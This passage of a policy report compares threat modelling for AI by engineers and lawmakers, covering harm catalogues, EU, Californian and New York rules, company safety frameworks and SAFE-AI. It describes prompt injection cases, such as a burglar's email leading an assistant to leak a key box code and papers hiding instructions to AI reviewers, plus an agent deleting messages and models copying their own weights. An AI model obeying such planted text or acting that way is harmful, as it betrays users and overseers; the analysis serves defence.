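| Party | How it could cause harm |
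|---|---|
| Model provider | Misuses the data people send, or gives false or dangerous answers |
| Sources of training data | Publish material that corrupts the model |
| Model customers | Try to get forbidden output, such as child abuse images or help with a biological weapon |
| External data | An email contains instructions that make an agent leak its user's mail |
| External systems | A website or tool returns false results or hidden instructions |

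Any one of the parties involved in an AI system can make the whole system misbehave. Rescorla shows how quickly their number grows, using the example of software that records a medical visit and writes up the notes. This involves the patient, the doctor's practice, the transcription company, the model's maker and the company that stores the records. Running the model locally would keep the recording from the model's maker, but the transcription and records companies would still have the patient's data. The practice chose the transcription company, and the patient has no relationship with it.

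This is more useful to a lawmaker than a list of attacks, because laws place duties on people and organisations. It also supplies some of what ATHI lacks, since each row suggests who might have to change their conduct. The rows for external data and external systems are less helpful because they don't identify a person or organisation, so a lawmaker must still ask who wrote the email or runs the website. The five parties also leave out people who are affected without taking part, such as the patient, whom Rescorla has to add in the medical example.

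He then separates safety from security. In a safety problem, nobody involved is malicious. For example, an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety. A security problem has at least one malicious party. For example, in 2025 a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 academic papers, some of them telling any AI reviewer to give only a positive review. Both kinds of problem arise because models are unpredictable, but an attacker can search for inputs that make a model fail.

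The separation is useful for law because the remedies differ. A state can punish or exclude a malicious party. If nobody was malicious, it has to rely on measures such as testing, standards of care or compensation.

But intent is hard to establish, as Rescorla's own cases show. When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, some users invent a story to get past the refusal ("I will get fired if you don't help"), as an attacker would. A company that designs a chatbot to hold people's attention may not want to hurt them, yet may ignore evidence that the chatbot does. Some Chinese models refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, which their makers may regard as filtering and historians as censorship. A law that depended on whether a party was malicious would be hardest to apply in cases like these. Many other writers use "safety" more broadly, to include deliberate misuse,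 so a policymaker who reads several reports needs to check which meaning applies in each.

In the second half of his draft, Rescorla turns to particular harms and asks in each case where intervention would work:

| Harm | Why controls on the model are not enough | Where Rescorla would act |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | Software can't tell from a picture whether its subject agreed. | Large AI services, social networks and messaging platforms |
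| Disinformation | Detectors make many errors, and people can remove hidden marks that identify AI images. | Proof of origin for genuine material, perhaps starting with what governments publish |
| Fraud with a cloned voice or face | People recognise each other by features that a model can copy. | Better checks on who is calling |
| Cyberattacks | Models with public weights can already find weaknesses in software. | Hospitals, power, water and transport, and widely used free software |
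| Chemical and biological weapons | Public models will answer without restrictions. | Controls on ingredients, and checks on orders for dangerous biological material |

Most of the remedies in the last column lie outside the model, which supports the argument for starting from the harm. But Rescorla may dismiss controls on the model too soon. He says the best Chinese models, whose weights are public, have trailed the best hosted ones by about six months to a year, although the gap may be closing. If he is right about the lag, controls on hosted models would at least delay the misuse of new abilities and give defenders more time.

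Measures outside the model can fail too. Mr. Deepfakes, a site known for sexual images made without consent, closed after press coverage and a new American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Rescorla cites research suggesting that the activity then moved to other sites and did not fall overall.

### Catalogues of harms

Rescorla chose a few harms that worry the public and policymakers. Two larger projects try to cover the field more systematically.

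The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- *Malicious use* covers criminal content such as scams, the manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
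- *Malfunctions* are failures of reliability and loss of control over AI systems.
- *Systemic risks* are effects on the labour market and on people's autonomy.

The first two groups roughly match what Rescorla calls security and safety, though the report places both under "safety". The third covers harms that are hard to describe with ATHI because no single actor or fault causes them.

Bengio and colleagues limit the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The narrower scope allows more detail, but a harm's omission from the new edition isn't a judgement that it is minor. The report summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes lawmakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof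 may leave the public exposed.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is broader, with 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier lists, and is intended as a shared reference for people in different sectors and countries (Slattery, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). It classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. It also sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from discrimination and fraud to environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*).

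Unlike ATHI, this catalogue is in visible use. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the centre and MIT classified over 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents, partly by the risks they address. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused harm, also includes MIT's categories. Matching laws to risks lets a government see which harms its laws don't mention, but not whether they prevent the harms they do mention.

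The categories can also group together harms that need different remedies. When the burglar emails the boiler company's assistant to get a key box code, a human causes the harm intentionally after the system's release, and the harm falls under privacy and security. The same labels fit a customer who gets a model to repeat private details from its training data. Limiting the lookup tool would stop the burglar but not the customer, because the private details come from the model itself.

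### Adding likelihood and responsibility

A list of 1,725 risks doesn't show which to address first. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Veeramony and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess the 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds so the organisers can see where their views converge and where they still differ.

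The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts, on average, gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their estimates were lower with practical, affordable countermeasures, but still above 5% for all 24 risks.

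The survey is a better guide to what worries the experts most than to how likely a disaster is. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in damage, or led to something like the collapse of democratic norms, so a 10% chance of catastrophe can refer to very different events. The 18 risks are also not independent. For example, a large cyberattack planned with AI might count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", which are both among the top five. The risks therefore can't be combined as if they were independent, which at exactly 10% each would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85).

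Its most useful addition for lawmakers is the set of questions about responsibility. The experts judged who ought to lead on each risk, who has the skills and resources to deal with it, and who contributes to the harm. They placed the main responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. The MIT team compares this to aviation, where passengers are exposed to the risk but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing crashes.

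Slattery, one of the survey's co-authors, told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to learn "who needs to do what differently". The survey covers who should act more fully than what they should do differently. For example, a finding that developers are responsible for fraud doesn't identify which change would reduce it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative keeps its collection of countermeasures separate from its lists of risks, incidents and laws, and has built a prototype to connect them.

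### From a catalogue to a threat scenario

A threat scenario shows how a harm comes about, so a lawmaker can see where someone could interrupt it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains how such scenarios inform decisions about misuse. The analyst describes the people who might do harm, what a model would enable them to do, the most plausible routes to harm, and the damage to expect. This helps show which of the model's abilities would raise the risk, which countermeasures would work best, and how strong they need to be.

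"Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" is one entry in MIT's catalogue. Rescorla mentions a case from 2025 in which a mother paid $15,000 after a fake version of her daughter said she was in legal trouble. Such a fraud might proceed like this:

| Step | Who could interrupt it | Weakness of that remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster finds a recording of the daughter. | The daughter, by keeping recordings private | Many people post videos, and a short sample may be enough. |
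| A model copies her voice. | The model's provider, by requiring consent | The fraudster can use a model with public weights. |
| The "daughter" calls and asks for money urgently. | Phone companies, by showing whether the number is genuine | She can say that she has lost her phone and borrowed another. |
| The mother sends the money. | Her bank, by delaying an unusual payment | Some genuine emergencies have to wait. |

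The table gives the legislature a specific question to debate that isn't in the catalogue entry, though it doesn't settle which law to pass. If most victims pay by bank transfer, a short delay on transfers might prevent more fraud than any rule for AI developers, but it would do nothing if they pay in cash.

With weapons, a scenario can also show whether AI matters to the outcome at all. Rescorla asks how much a lack of knowledge holds attackers back, and how much a model would add to what they know. In a past experiment, two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published sources alone, but the nuclear material would have been much harder to get. For chemical and biological weapons, many of the ingredients are easier to obtain and the laboratory work is difficult and sometimes dangerous, so a model's advice could make more difference. A catalogue that puts all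 these weapons under one heading hides this difference between them.

Scenarios have a weakness that follows from Miessler's point about stories. Each added detail can make a story more convincing, but it also makes that exact sequence of events less likely. A committee that has heard a vivid account of a cloned daughter may neglect duller frauds that cost more. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which discusses who should get early access to AI systems with strong hacking skills, suggests a partial remedy. It recommends that threat models include not only concrete scenarios but also an assessment of whether the misuse is feasible and what it would cost, and an estimate of the attackers' motives and abilities. A catalogue also helps, because it lists harms for which nobody has told a story.

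Systemic risks such as unemployment fit this form least well because the path to harm has no actor to stop. A lawmaker can still ask which policies would change the outcome under different assumptions about how fast AI improves and spreads. Bengio and colleagues draw on work by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and by the Forecasting Research Institute to describe several possible futures. They also call these "scenarios", but each describes how AI might develop, not how an attacker would use it.

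## Threat scenarios in laws, codes and company safety frameworks

The EU, California and New York legally require some of this harm-first work, and the UK and several standards bodies recommend threat modelling for AI. Their rules differ in who must do the work, how detailed it must be and who may read the result. The duty to analyse catastrophes falls mainly on the few companies that train the most capable models. Rules about attacks on AI systems, which are closer to an engineer's threat model, cover many more companies.

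### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act has separate duties for AI systems in sensitive uses, which it calls high-risk, and for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Article 15 requires protection against attacks such as poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs crafted to cause an error, and attempts to extract confidential information. The provider of the ranking program would therefore have to consider an applicant who hides instructions to the program in a CV.

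The provider records this work in technical documentation that regulators, but not the public, can demand. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. They would probably not apply to the boiler company's email assistant, because the Act doesn't treat answering customers' emails as a high-risk use.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it.

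The Act leaves the method largely to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. CSET describes the safety and security part of the code, published in July 2025, as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the work in roughly five steps:

1. *List the risks.* Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company must also look for others, such as risks to privacy or democratic processes.
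2. *Write scenarios* in which each risk might come about.
3. *Model the pathways* from the model to the harm, using methods that are at least state of the art.
4. *Estimate the probability and severity* of the harm, in words or in numbers.
5. *Compare the result with risk tiers.* The company defines these tiers by what a model can do. They must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company adds a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

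The code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios with an "appropriate" level of detail, which leaves the company considerable choice. The choice of scenarios affects the tests, because evaluators must try at least as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as the attackers in the scenario could. If those attackers can retrain the model, the evaluators need to match what such a group could achieve. A company whose scenarios included only amateurs would have an easier test to pass, although the code also sets state-of-the-art methods as a general minimum.

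METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has written a template with sample tiers, scenarios, tests and safeguards. In its cyberattack sample, a model reaches an unacceptable tier if it can carry out sophisticated attacks by itself. Companies can adapt the wording, which the code does not prescribe. The template shows how little text the code strictly requires, so a regulator will have to check whether a company has analysed its own model or borrowed someone else's scenario.

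The code calls step 3 "systemic risk modelling". According to the European Commission's glossary, people often call this activity "threat modelling", but the code does not use that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

### Naming the attackers that security must withstand

The code deals with the theft of a model separately from its misuse. Each company must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. It can't name only amateurs, because the goal has to include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as hostile operations with:

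- the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- several months and up to €1 million for the operation
- substantial existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the company

This is close to the third of RAND's five categories of attacker and is precise enough for an outside tester to imitate. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies, and AI models that copy their own weights out of the company.

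The code does not require every company to plan for attacks by foreign states. They come under "other expected threat actors", which each company must identify based on what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. A company could therefore leave out the most capable attackers, but it would have to describe its security goal to the regulator and show how its defences meet it.

The security duty ends when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download them. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. The duties to analyse and reduce misuse still apply to a published model.

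### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Companies give the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, their unredacted safety framework within five business days of its approval. They must normally also send the office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The report contains the risk modelling results, risk estimates, test results and reasons for going ahead. It has to state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that officials can judge the results. Companies update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless little has changed.

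The public sees much less, because a company publishes only summaries, and only if they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Officials can ask why a scenario omits an obvious attacker only if there are enough of them to read the reports. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to about 5–15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's threshold within a few years. They recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

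### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, starts from a harm that lawmakers defined. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

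Developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do about that risk, and how they protect unreleased weights. It must also cover models they use only internally. The law does not require them to write out scenarios or, as the EU's code does, to name the attackers their security should withstand.

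The public can read the framework. A company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must say what kind of material it removed. The company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise little. A prosecutor can check whether a company kept a commitment to halt a release when a model passes a certain test, but can check much less if the company promised only to take "appropriate" measures.

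New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's approach. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It is too early to say whether officials in either state will challenge a framework because its threat analysis is weak.

### Codes that ask for threat modelling directly

The UK's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, uses "threat modelling" in a sense much closer to the engineer's. It asks developers and the organisations that run AI systems to model threats, including attacks specific to AI such as data poisoning and the reconstruction of training data, and to revisit the threat model when they add or change a setting. Developers should also tell the organisations running a system about any threats they can't resolve, so that those organisations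 can add them to their own threat models. The boiler company would then have firmer information about the hosted model than its own assumptions.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, the UK code applies to all AI systems, from the first plans until an organisation stops using them. The boiler company's map of its assistant and its list of threats would therefore be relevant to the code, whereas the EU's rules on systemic risk would apply only to the company that made the model. But the code is voluntary, and the boiler company does not have to show its threat model to anyone.

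The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned from the start to base a global standard on the code. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has since turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Even when no law requires a standard, customers can make it a condition of a contract, and a large customer could then ask to see evidence of the threat modelling.

NIST is writing an AI profile for its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that many organisations already use to manage security. The preliminary draft of December 2025 covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. The profile is voluntary, like the UK code, and adds AI to the risk assessments an organisation already makes. The boiler company would therefore consider phone calls to its staff that use a forged voice, as well as hostile emails to its AI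 assistant.

### How company frameworks work backwards

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit of governments in Seoul, and lawmakers have since built on them. A typical framework begins with a catastrophic outcome and describes a scenario that could lead to it. The company then identifies the ability a model would need for the scenario to succeed, sets a threshold for that ability, and decides which safeguards to apply if a model reaches it.

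According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI and rates AI companies, Anthropic maps plausible scenarios by actor, route of attack and harm, and uses them to judge whether a model is near one of the company's capability thresholds. It then also maps how an adversary could misuse the model after release. The scenarios have nearly the same parts as Miessler's ATHI, but the threshold connects them to a test and a decision.

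The version of Meta's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed is a good example because it publishes most of the steps. This is how it deals with one cyberattack:

| Step | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Outcome | An automated attack breaks into a large company that follows good security practice. |
| Scenario | AI carries out the whole attack, from entering the network to holding the company to ransom or stealing its most valuable secrets. It does so quickly, or for much less than criminals charge. |
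| Ability needed | The model reliably solves complex hacking challenges at the level of a professional. |
| Threshold | The model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out the scenario. |
| Safeguard | Only a small number of experts may use the model, and development stops if safeguards fail. |

An outsider can question each step. The challenges are "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. A model may do well in them and still fail against a real company whose staff notice the intrusion and respond. The scenario also doesn't cover a model that can't complete the whole attack but might help a criminal with the hardest part. It specifies the price and speed of the attack but gives no attacker profile of the kind Zhang wants.

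The word "uniquely" matters even more, because if a competitor has already released a model that can carry out the attack, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it and so doesn't reach the threshold, however much damage the attack might do. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also had clauses that took other companies' models or safeguards into account. The case for such clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if attackers can use a rival's model. But if every company measures itself against the others, each has a reason to lower its standard when another does.

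Other frameworks define some thresholds more exactly. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example, is met when an improvement as large as that from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. Most of the companies used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help was meaningful. None set a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them. A company may therefore be able to tell from its framework when it must act, but not whether it has done enough.

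### The 2025 evaluation of company frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, published their evaluation in December 2025. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. A revised edition in 2026 gives overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the frameworks for each criterion would score 54%.

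Risk modelling accounts for a tenth of the total. Its score combines three parts:

risk modelling = 0.4 × publication + 0.4 × method + 0.2 × outside review

To get full marks for publication, a company must publish a model of how harm could arise from each kind of risk it identifies, leaving out dangerous details. The method should break each path to harm into separate, measurable steps, for example with a fault tree (a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes). It should also use test findings and rank the paths by probability and severity. Independent experts should then review the result.

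| Company | Publication | Method | Outside review | Risk modelling | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 39% | 25% | 41% | 21% |
| xAI | 50% | 2% | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 21% | 50% | 29% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 9% | 25% | 18% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 9% | 0% | 13% | 20% |

The main complaint about risk modelling is that readers can't follow the path from a model to a harm. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal paths. xAI described five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. The evaluation calls this the leading practice in the industry. No company published the probability and severity of its scenarios, so an outsider can't tell whether a company chose a scenario because it was likely, severe, or easy to test.

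The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, which is little indication of how safe the companies are. xAI had the second-highest score for risk modelling but the lowest, 5%, for treating the risks. A company can explain how a disaster would happen and still do little to prevent it. A company with good internal threat models would also lose marks if it didn't publish them. The evaluation checks whether a commitment exists, not whether the threshold or method is any good.

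SaferAI also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. Their benchmark is deliberately demanding, and low marks are to be expected in a field only a few years old. But anyone can confirm the lack of published paths by reading the frameworks, whatever the marking scheme.

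### Why companies withhold detail, and whether they now publish more

A full account of how to make a weapon with a model's help could help someone make one. So in its framework, Microsoft promises to publish information about its models' abilities while taking care to "minimize information hazards". A detailed account of safeguards can also show attackers where to look for gaps, and companies have trade secrets to protect. The EU's code and California's law both allow companies to remove material for such reasons.

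These reasons justify leaving out details, but not whole scenarios. xAI published its five steps without giving usable instructions, and the evaluation requires only versions with the dangerous parts removed. The reasons are even weaker for fraud, since criminals would learn nothing new from a general description of a cloned voice and an urgent request for money. Companies may also be vague because a regulator or a court can hold them to a detailed promise.

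Later versions of the frameworks are not consistently more open. Google DeepMind's second version listed updated threat modelling among the evidence the company would use to monitor its safeguards after release, while the third refers only to "post-market monitoring". The second also described the help with weapons that would concern the company, including scientific protocols with both peaceful and harmful uses. The third replaced this description with "uplift in reference scenarios". The new wording ties the threshold more directly to scenarios, but readers who can't see those scenarios learn less than before.

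xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds and a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, in August, dropped both. Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for the changes at either company, and point out that a company may simplify its public text while its internal work improves.

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, too late for the evaluation to score the new version. The company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards, and explained why at length. The new policy also introduces regular Risk Reports, in which the company is meant to explain how a model's abilities, the threats it could pose and the company's safeguards relate to one another. These reports address the complaint about missing causal paths more directly than the earlier policy did, if the public versions keep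 enough of the reasoning for outsiders to follow.

Companies that follow the EU's code must now record how and why they change their safety frameworks. They give that record to the AI Office along with the unredacted framework, so European officials should be able to see whether a company has dropped a threat scenario or only stopped publishing it.

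## How frameworks for policymakers differ from those for engineers

An engineer's threat model should lead to a change in one system, while a policymaker's should lead to a duty for some person or organisation. Most of the other differences follow from this. For example, a team repairing the boiler company's email assistant has to know which tool gave out the key box code, but a legislature that wants fewer such burglaries has to know who could have prevented them.

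| | For engineers | For policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A part of one system, or a flow between two parts | A harm and the path that leads to it |
| Attacker | Often absent; the team asks what anyone at this point could read or change | A kind of person or group, with motives and resources |
| Level of detail | Enough to change a setting or a line of code | Enough to say what conduct a rule covers |
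| Time span | Until the design next changes | Years |
| Standard of evidence | A test that a colleague can repeat | Past incidents, surveys and expert judgement |
| Output | A fix | A duty |
| Who must act | The owner of the part | Anyone the law can reach, such as a developer, a bank or a phone company |

These tendencies have exceptions. The EU's code of practice describes some attackers in enough detail to include their budget, which few engineers do. Microsoft tells engineering teams to treat biased answers and persuasive but wrong ones as seriously as security failures, so its guidance includes harms that policymakers often start with.

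Engineers can often ignore the attacker's identity because a good fix, such as restricting the lookup tool, works against everyone. Policymakers have to distinguish between people because courts can punish a burglar but may be unable to reach a fraud gang abroad, and there is no reason to punish a customer who pasted in the wrong text.

The level of detail depends largely on how long the document has to last. An engineering team can redraw its diagram whenever it adds a tool, which is more often than a legislature can rewrite a law. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to use general words and leave the details to standards and regulators, even though engineers find those words hard to apply.

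Engineers also have better evidence because they can experiment. The boiler company can send its assistant a hostile email and see what happens. Policymakers can't test a law by causing the harm it is meant to prevent, and for the worst outcomes there may be no past case to study. Yet their mistakes usually do more harm than an engineer's, because their decisions bind thousands of companies.

### One email, described twice

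The burglar's email could appear in the boiler company's threat model like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Customer lookup tool |
| Boundary | An outsider's text enters the prompt, and the model can then call a tool that reads every record. |
| Threat type | Elevation of privilege, leading to information disclosure |
| Control | The customer logs in before the model sees the message. The program around the model then restricts the tool to that customer's record. |
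| Test | Log in as one test customer and request 100 other customers' records directly from the tool. It must refuse every time. |

The threat types come from STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist. The test bypasses the model and calls the tool directly to check whether the control still works after an attacker has fooled the model. Sending hostile emails instead would show only whether the model resisted those particular emails.

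In ATHI, the framework of actor, technique, harm and impact, the same threat takes two sentences:

*A burglar (actor) emails a repair company and hides instructions for its AI assistant in the message (technique). The assistant replies with another customer's address and key box code (harm), and the burglar empties the house while its owner is at work (impact).*

Miessler intends ATHI for both lawmakers and the public, and this version would suit them. Someone could hear it once and repeat it correctly to a colleague. But it omits the lookup tool, so a reader might conclude that the company needs a better email filter or a model that is harder to fool, even though the assistant's access to every record made the burglary possible. It also provides no way to tell when the problem is solved.

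The engineer's entry doesn't mention the burglar, the house or its owner. A manager who read only the table could mistake the problem for a routine permissions fault that can wait. The entry also describes only one company. Many others may have connected an assistant to a customer database in the same way, and a legislature would want to know roughly how many before deciding whether the problem needs a law.

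### The remedy that each version hides

Restricting the lookup tool is probably the easiest reliable way to stop this attack, and only the engineer's version leads to it. A lawmaker working from the ATHI version would have no reason to ask about permissions and might instead require companies to screen incoming messages, which is a much weaker barrier.

The ATHI version makes it easier to ask who should pay when this happens. Under the four-question method, a team may accept a risk instead of fixing it, which is reasonable when the company bears the loss. Here, the homeowner bears most of the loss and never agreed to the risk. If a login system would cost the boiler company more than it expects to lose from damage to its reputation, the company might leave the fault in place, and that would make financial sense for the company. A law that made the company liable for the burglary would change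 the calculation, but an engineer looking for a component to change would not find that remedy.

The lawmaker would still have to decide which company to make responsible. The boiler company, as the deployer, chose what its lookup tool could read. The model's provider can train the model to resist hidden instructions, which helps all its customers at once, but it can't see which records each customer's tools will return.

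If the provider had to pay for every burglary, it might forbid small companies from connecting its model to personal records. If it never had to pay, it would have less reason to improve the model, and a boiler repair company may not know what to guard against. One reasonable approach would be to hold deployers responsible for their tools' permissions and providers responsible for warning deployers about known weaknesses. But a lawmaker could divide responsibility this way only after learning from an engineer that the fault lay in the permissions.

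### The dispute over a shared framework

That dependence is a good reason to want one framework for both groups. Cunningham and Dotter argue that AI security needs the kind of shared language that changed ordinary cybersecurity. If "prompt injection" means the same thing in an incident report, a contract and a regulation, fewer people will misunderstand each other. MITRE has already taken its engineers' vocabulary to policymakers by citing ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques, in *A Sensible Regulatory Framework For AI Security* (2023).

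A shared framework would also let people trace a legal duty to the control that fulfils it. An official could ask the boiler company how it meets a duty to protect customers' records, and the company could point to the restriction on its lookup tool and the result of the test. An engineer who wanted to remove an inconvenient login could see which duty depended on it. After a burglary, an investigator could find out whether the law had required too little or the company had failed to comply.

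The main argument against a shared framework is that the two groups make different decisions and so need different information. The boiler company's engineers can restrict the lookup tool without knowing how many companies have the same fault, and a legislature can set liability without knowing which program checks the login. A document with everything both groups need would be long, and each group would have to skip most of it.

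Vocabulary may be a smaller problem than uncertainty about what a model is. A minister who knows what "prompt injection" means may still not know whether a threat model is a prediction, a checklist or a story. *Navigating the Landscape of Security Modelling* describes tensions between disciplines over what a model in digital security should be, and difficulty in explaining the merits of different kinds of model to policymakers.

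Readers can also misinterpret documents that pass from one group to the other. The boiler company's team knew how much its injection score depended on one uncertain estimate, because they had argued about it. An official who received scores from 50 companies would see none of those arguments and might rank the companies by meaningless differences.

Scores that companies publish can be misread in the same way. Anthropic gives people and groups who misuse its models a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Such a score can help a company's staff decide which cases to examine first, but someone outside the company might mistake a score of 80 for an 80% chance of an attack.

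Frameworks for policymakers, in turn, can be too vague for engineers to apply. If a law requires "appropriate" protection against manipulation, an engineer can't turn that word into a test. The boiler company could buy an email filter, record that it has appropriate protection and leave the lookup tool unchanged.

These objections apply more to a single document than to a common reference. The engineers could keep their table and the legislature its scenario, as long as both used the same name for the threat and someone maintained the link between the table and the scenario. MITRE has published two projects that try to make such links, one from attacks to government controls and the other from incidents to briefings.

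### SAFE-AI

US law requires federal agencies to protect their information systems. They generally do so by choosing controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which long predates the common use of language models. As of April 2025, NIST had not revised it for AI. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) tried to fill the gap with controls already in the catalogue, so that agencies would not need a new procedure.

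They list 40 threats and concerns and relate most of them to techniques in ATLAS. They divide an AI system into four elements:

- the *environment*, such as networks and storage
- the *platform*, meaning the AI software and other programs around the model
- the *model*
- the *data* used to train and tune it

For each threat, they explain the concern in a paragraph, name the controls that apply to each element, and describe the risk that remains afterwards. A separate set of questions helps assessors to check the controls. If a federal agency ran an assistant like the boiler company's, an assessor could follow the burglar's attack through these links:

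| Link | What SAFE-AI provides |
|---|---|
| Technique | Prompt injection, with its ATLAS number |
| Concern | The system takes in a malicious prompt from an outside source during normal work, and the user may never notice. |
| Controls | Least privilege (no more access than the task needs), input checks, monitoring, review of records, protection against malicious code, and limits on who can change the system |
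| Question for the system's owner | What permissions do the model's plugins have, and how does the owner prevent excessive ones? |
| Remaining risk | Hostile text can come from any source that the owner doesn't control, and an innocent-looking prompt may exploit an unknown flaw. |

Supporters of a shared framework want this traceability, which links an attack that researchers have described to a control that an agency already knows, and then to a question about the lookup tool.

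It also shows how an official's decision can change what engineers build. NIST groups its controls into baselines for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Least privilege is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. An official who rated the email assistant low-impact could therefore leave out the control that would have stopped the burglar, without discussing the lookup tool. Kressel and colleagues avoid this by recommending 100 controls, including least privilege, for the security plans of AI systems, whatever the baseline.

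The chain can still fail at several points. The six controls for indirect prompt injection are unranked, although least privilege would stop the burglar and a malicious-code scanner would not flag an instruction written in plain English. The model answer to the question about plugins is a form with a blank for the permissions, so an owner could truthfully write that the lookup tool reads every customer's record, and the assessor would have to recognise that as the fault. Parts of the list also seem written for one agency, since one entry concerns Google's document-reading software and another mentions the US tax authority.

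In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues expect most controls on AI services to be "hybrid", meaning that the agency deploying the service carries out part of a control and inherits the rest from the provider. The two have to establish exactly who does what. A legislature could use the same idea to divide liability for the burglary, but SAFE-AI only requires the parties to record how they divide responsibility. It provides no way to decide whether that division is fair to the victim.

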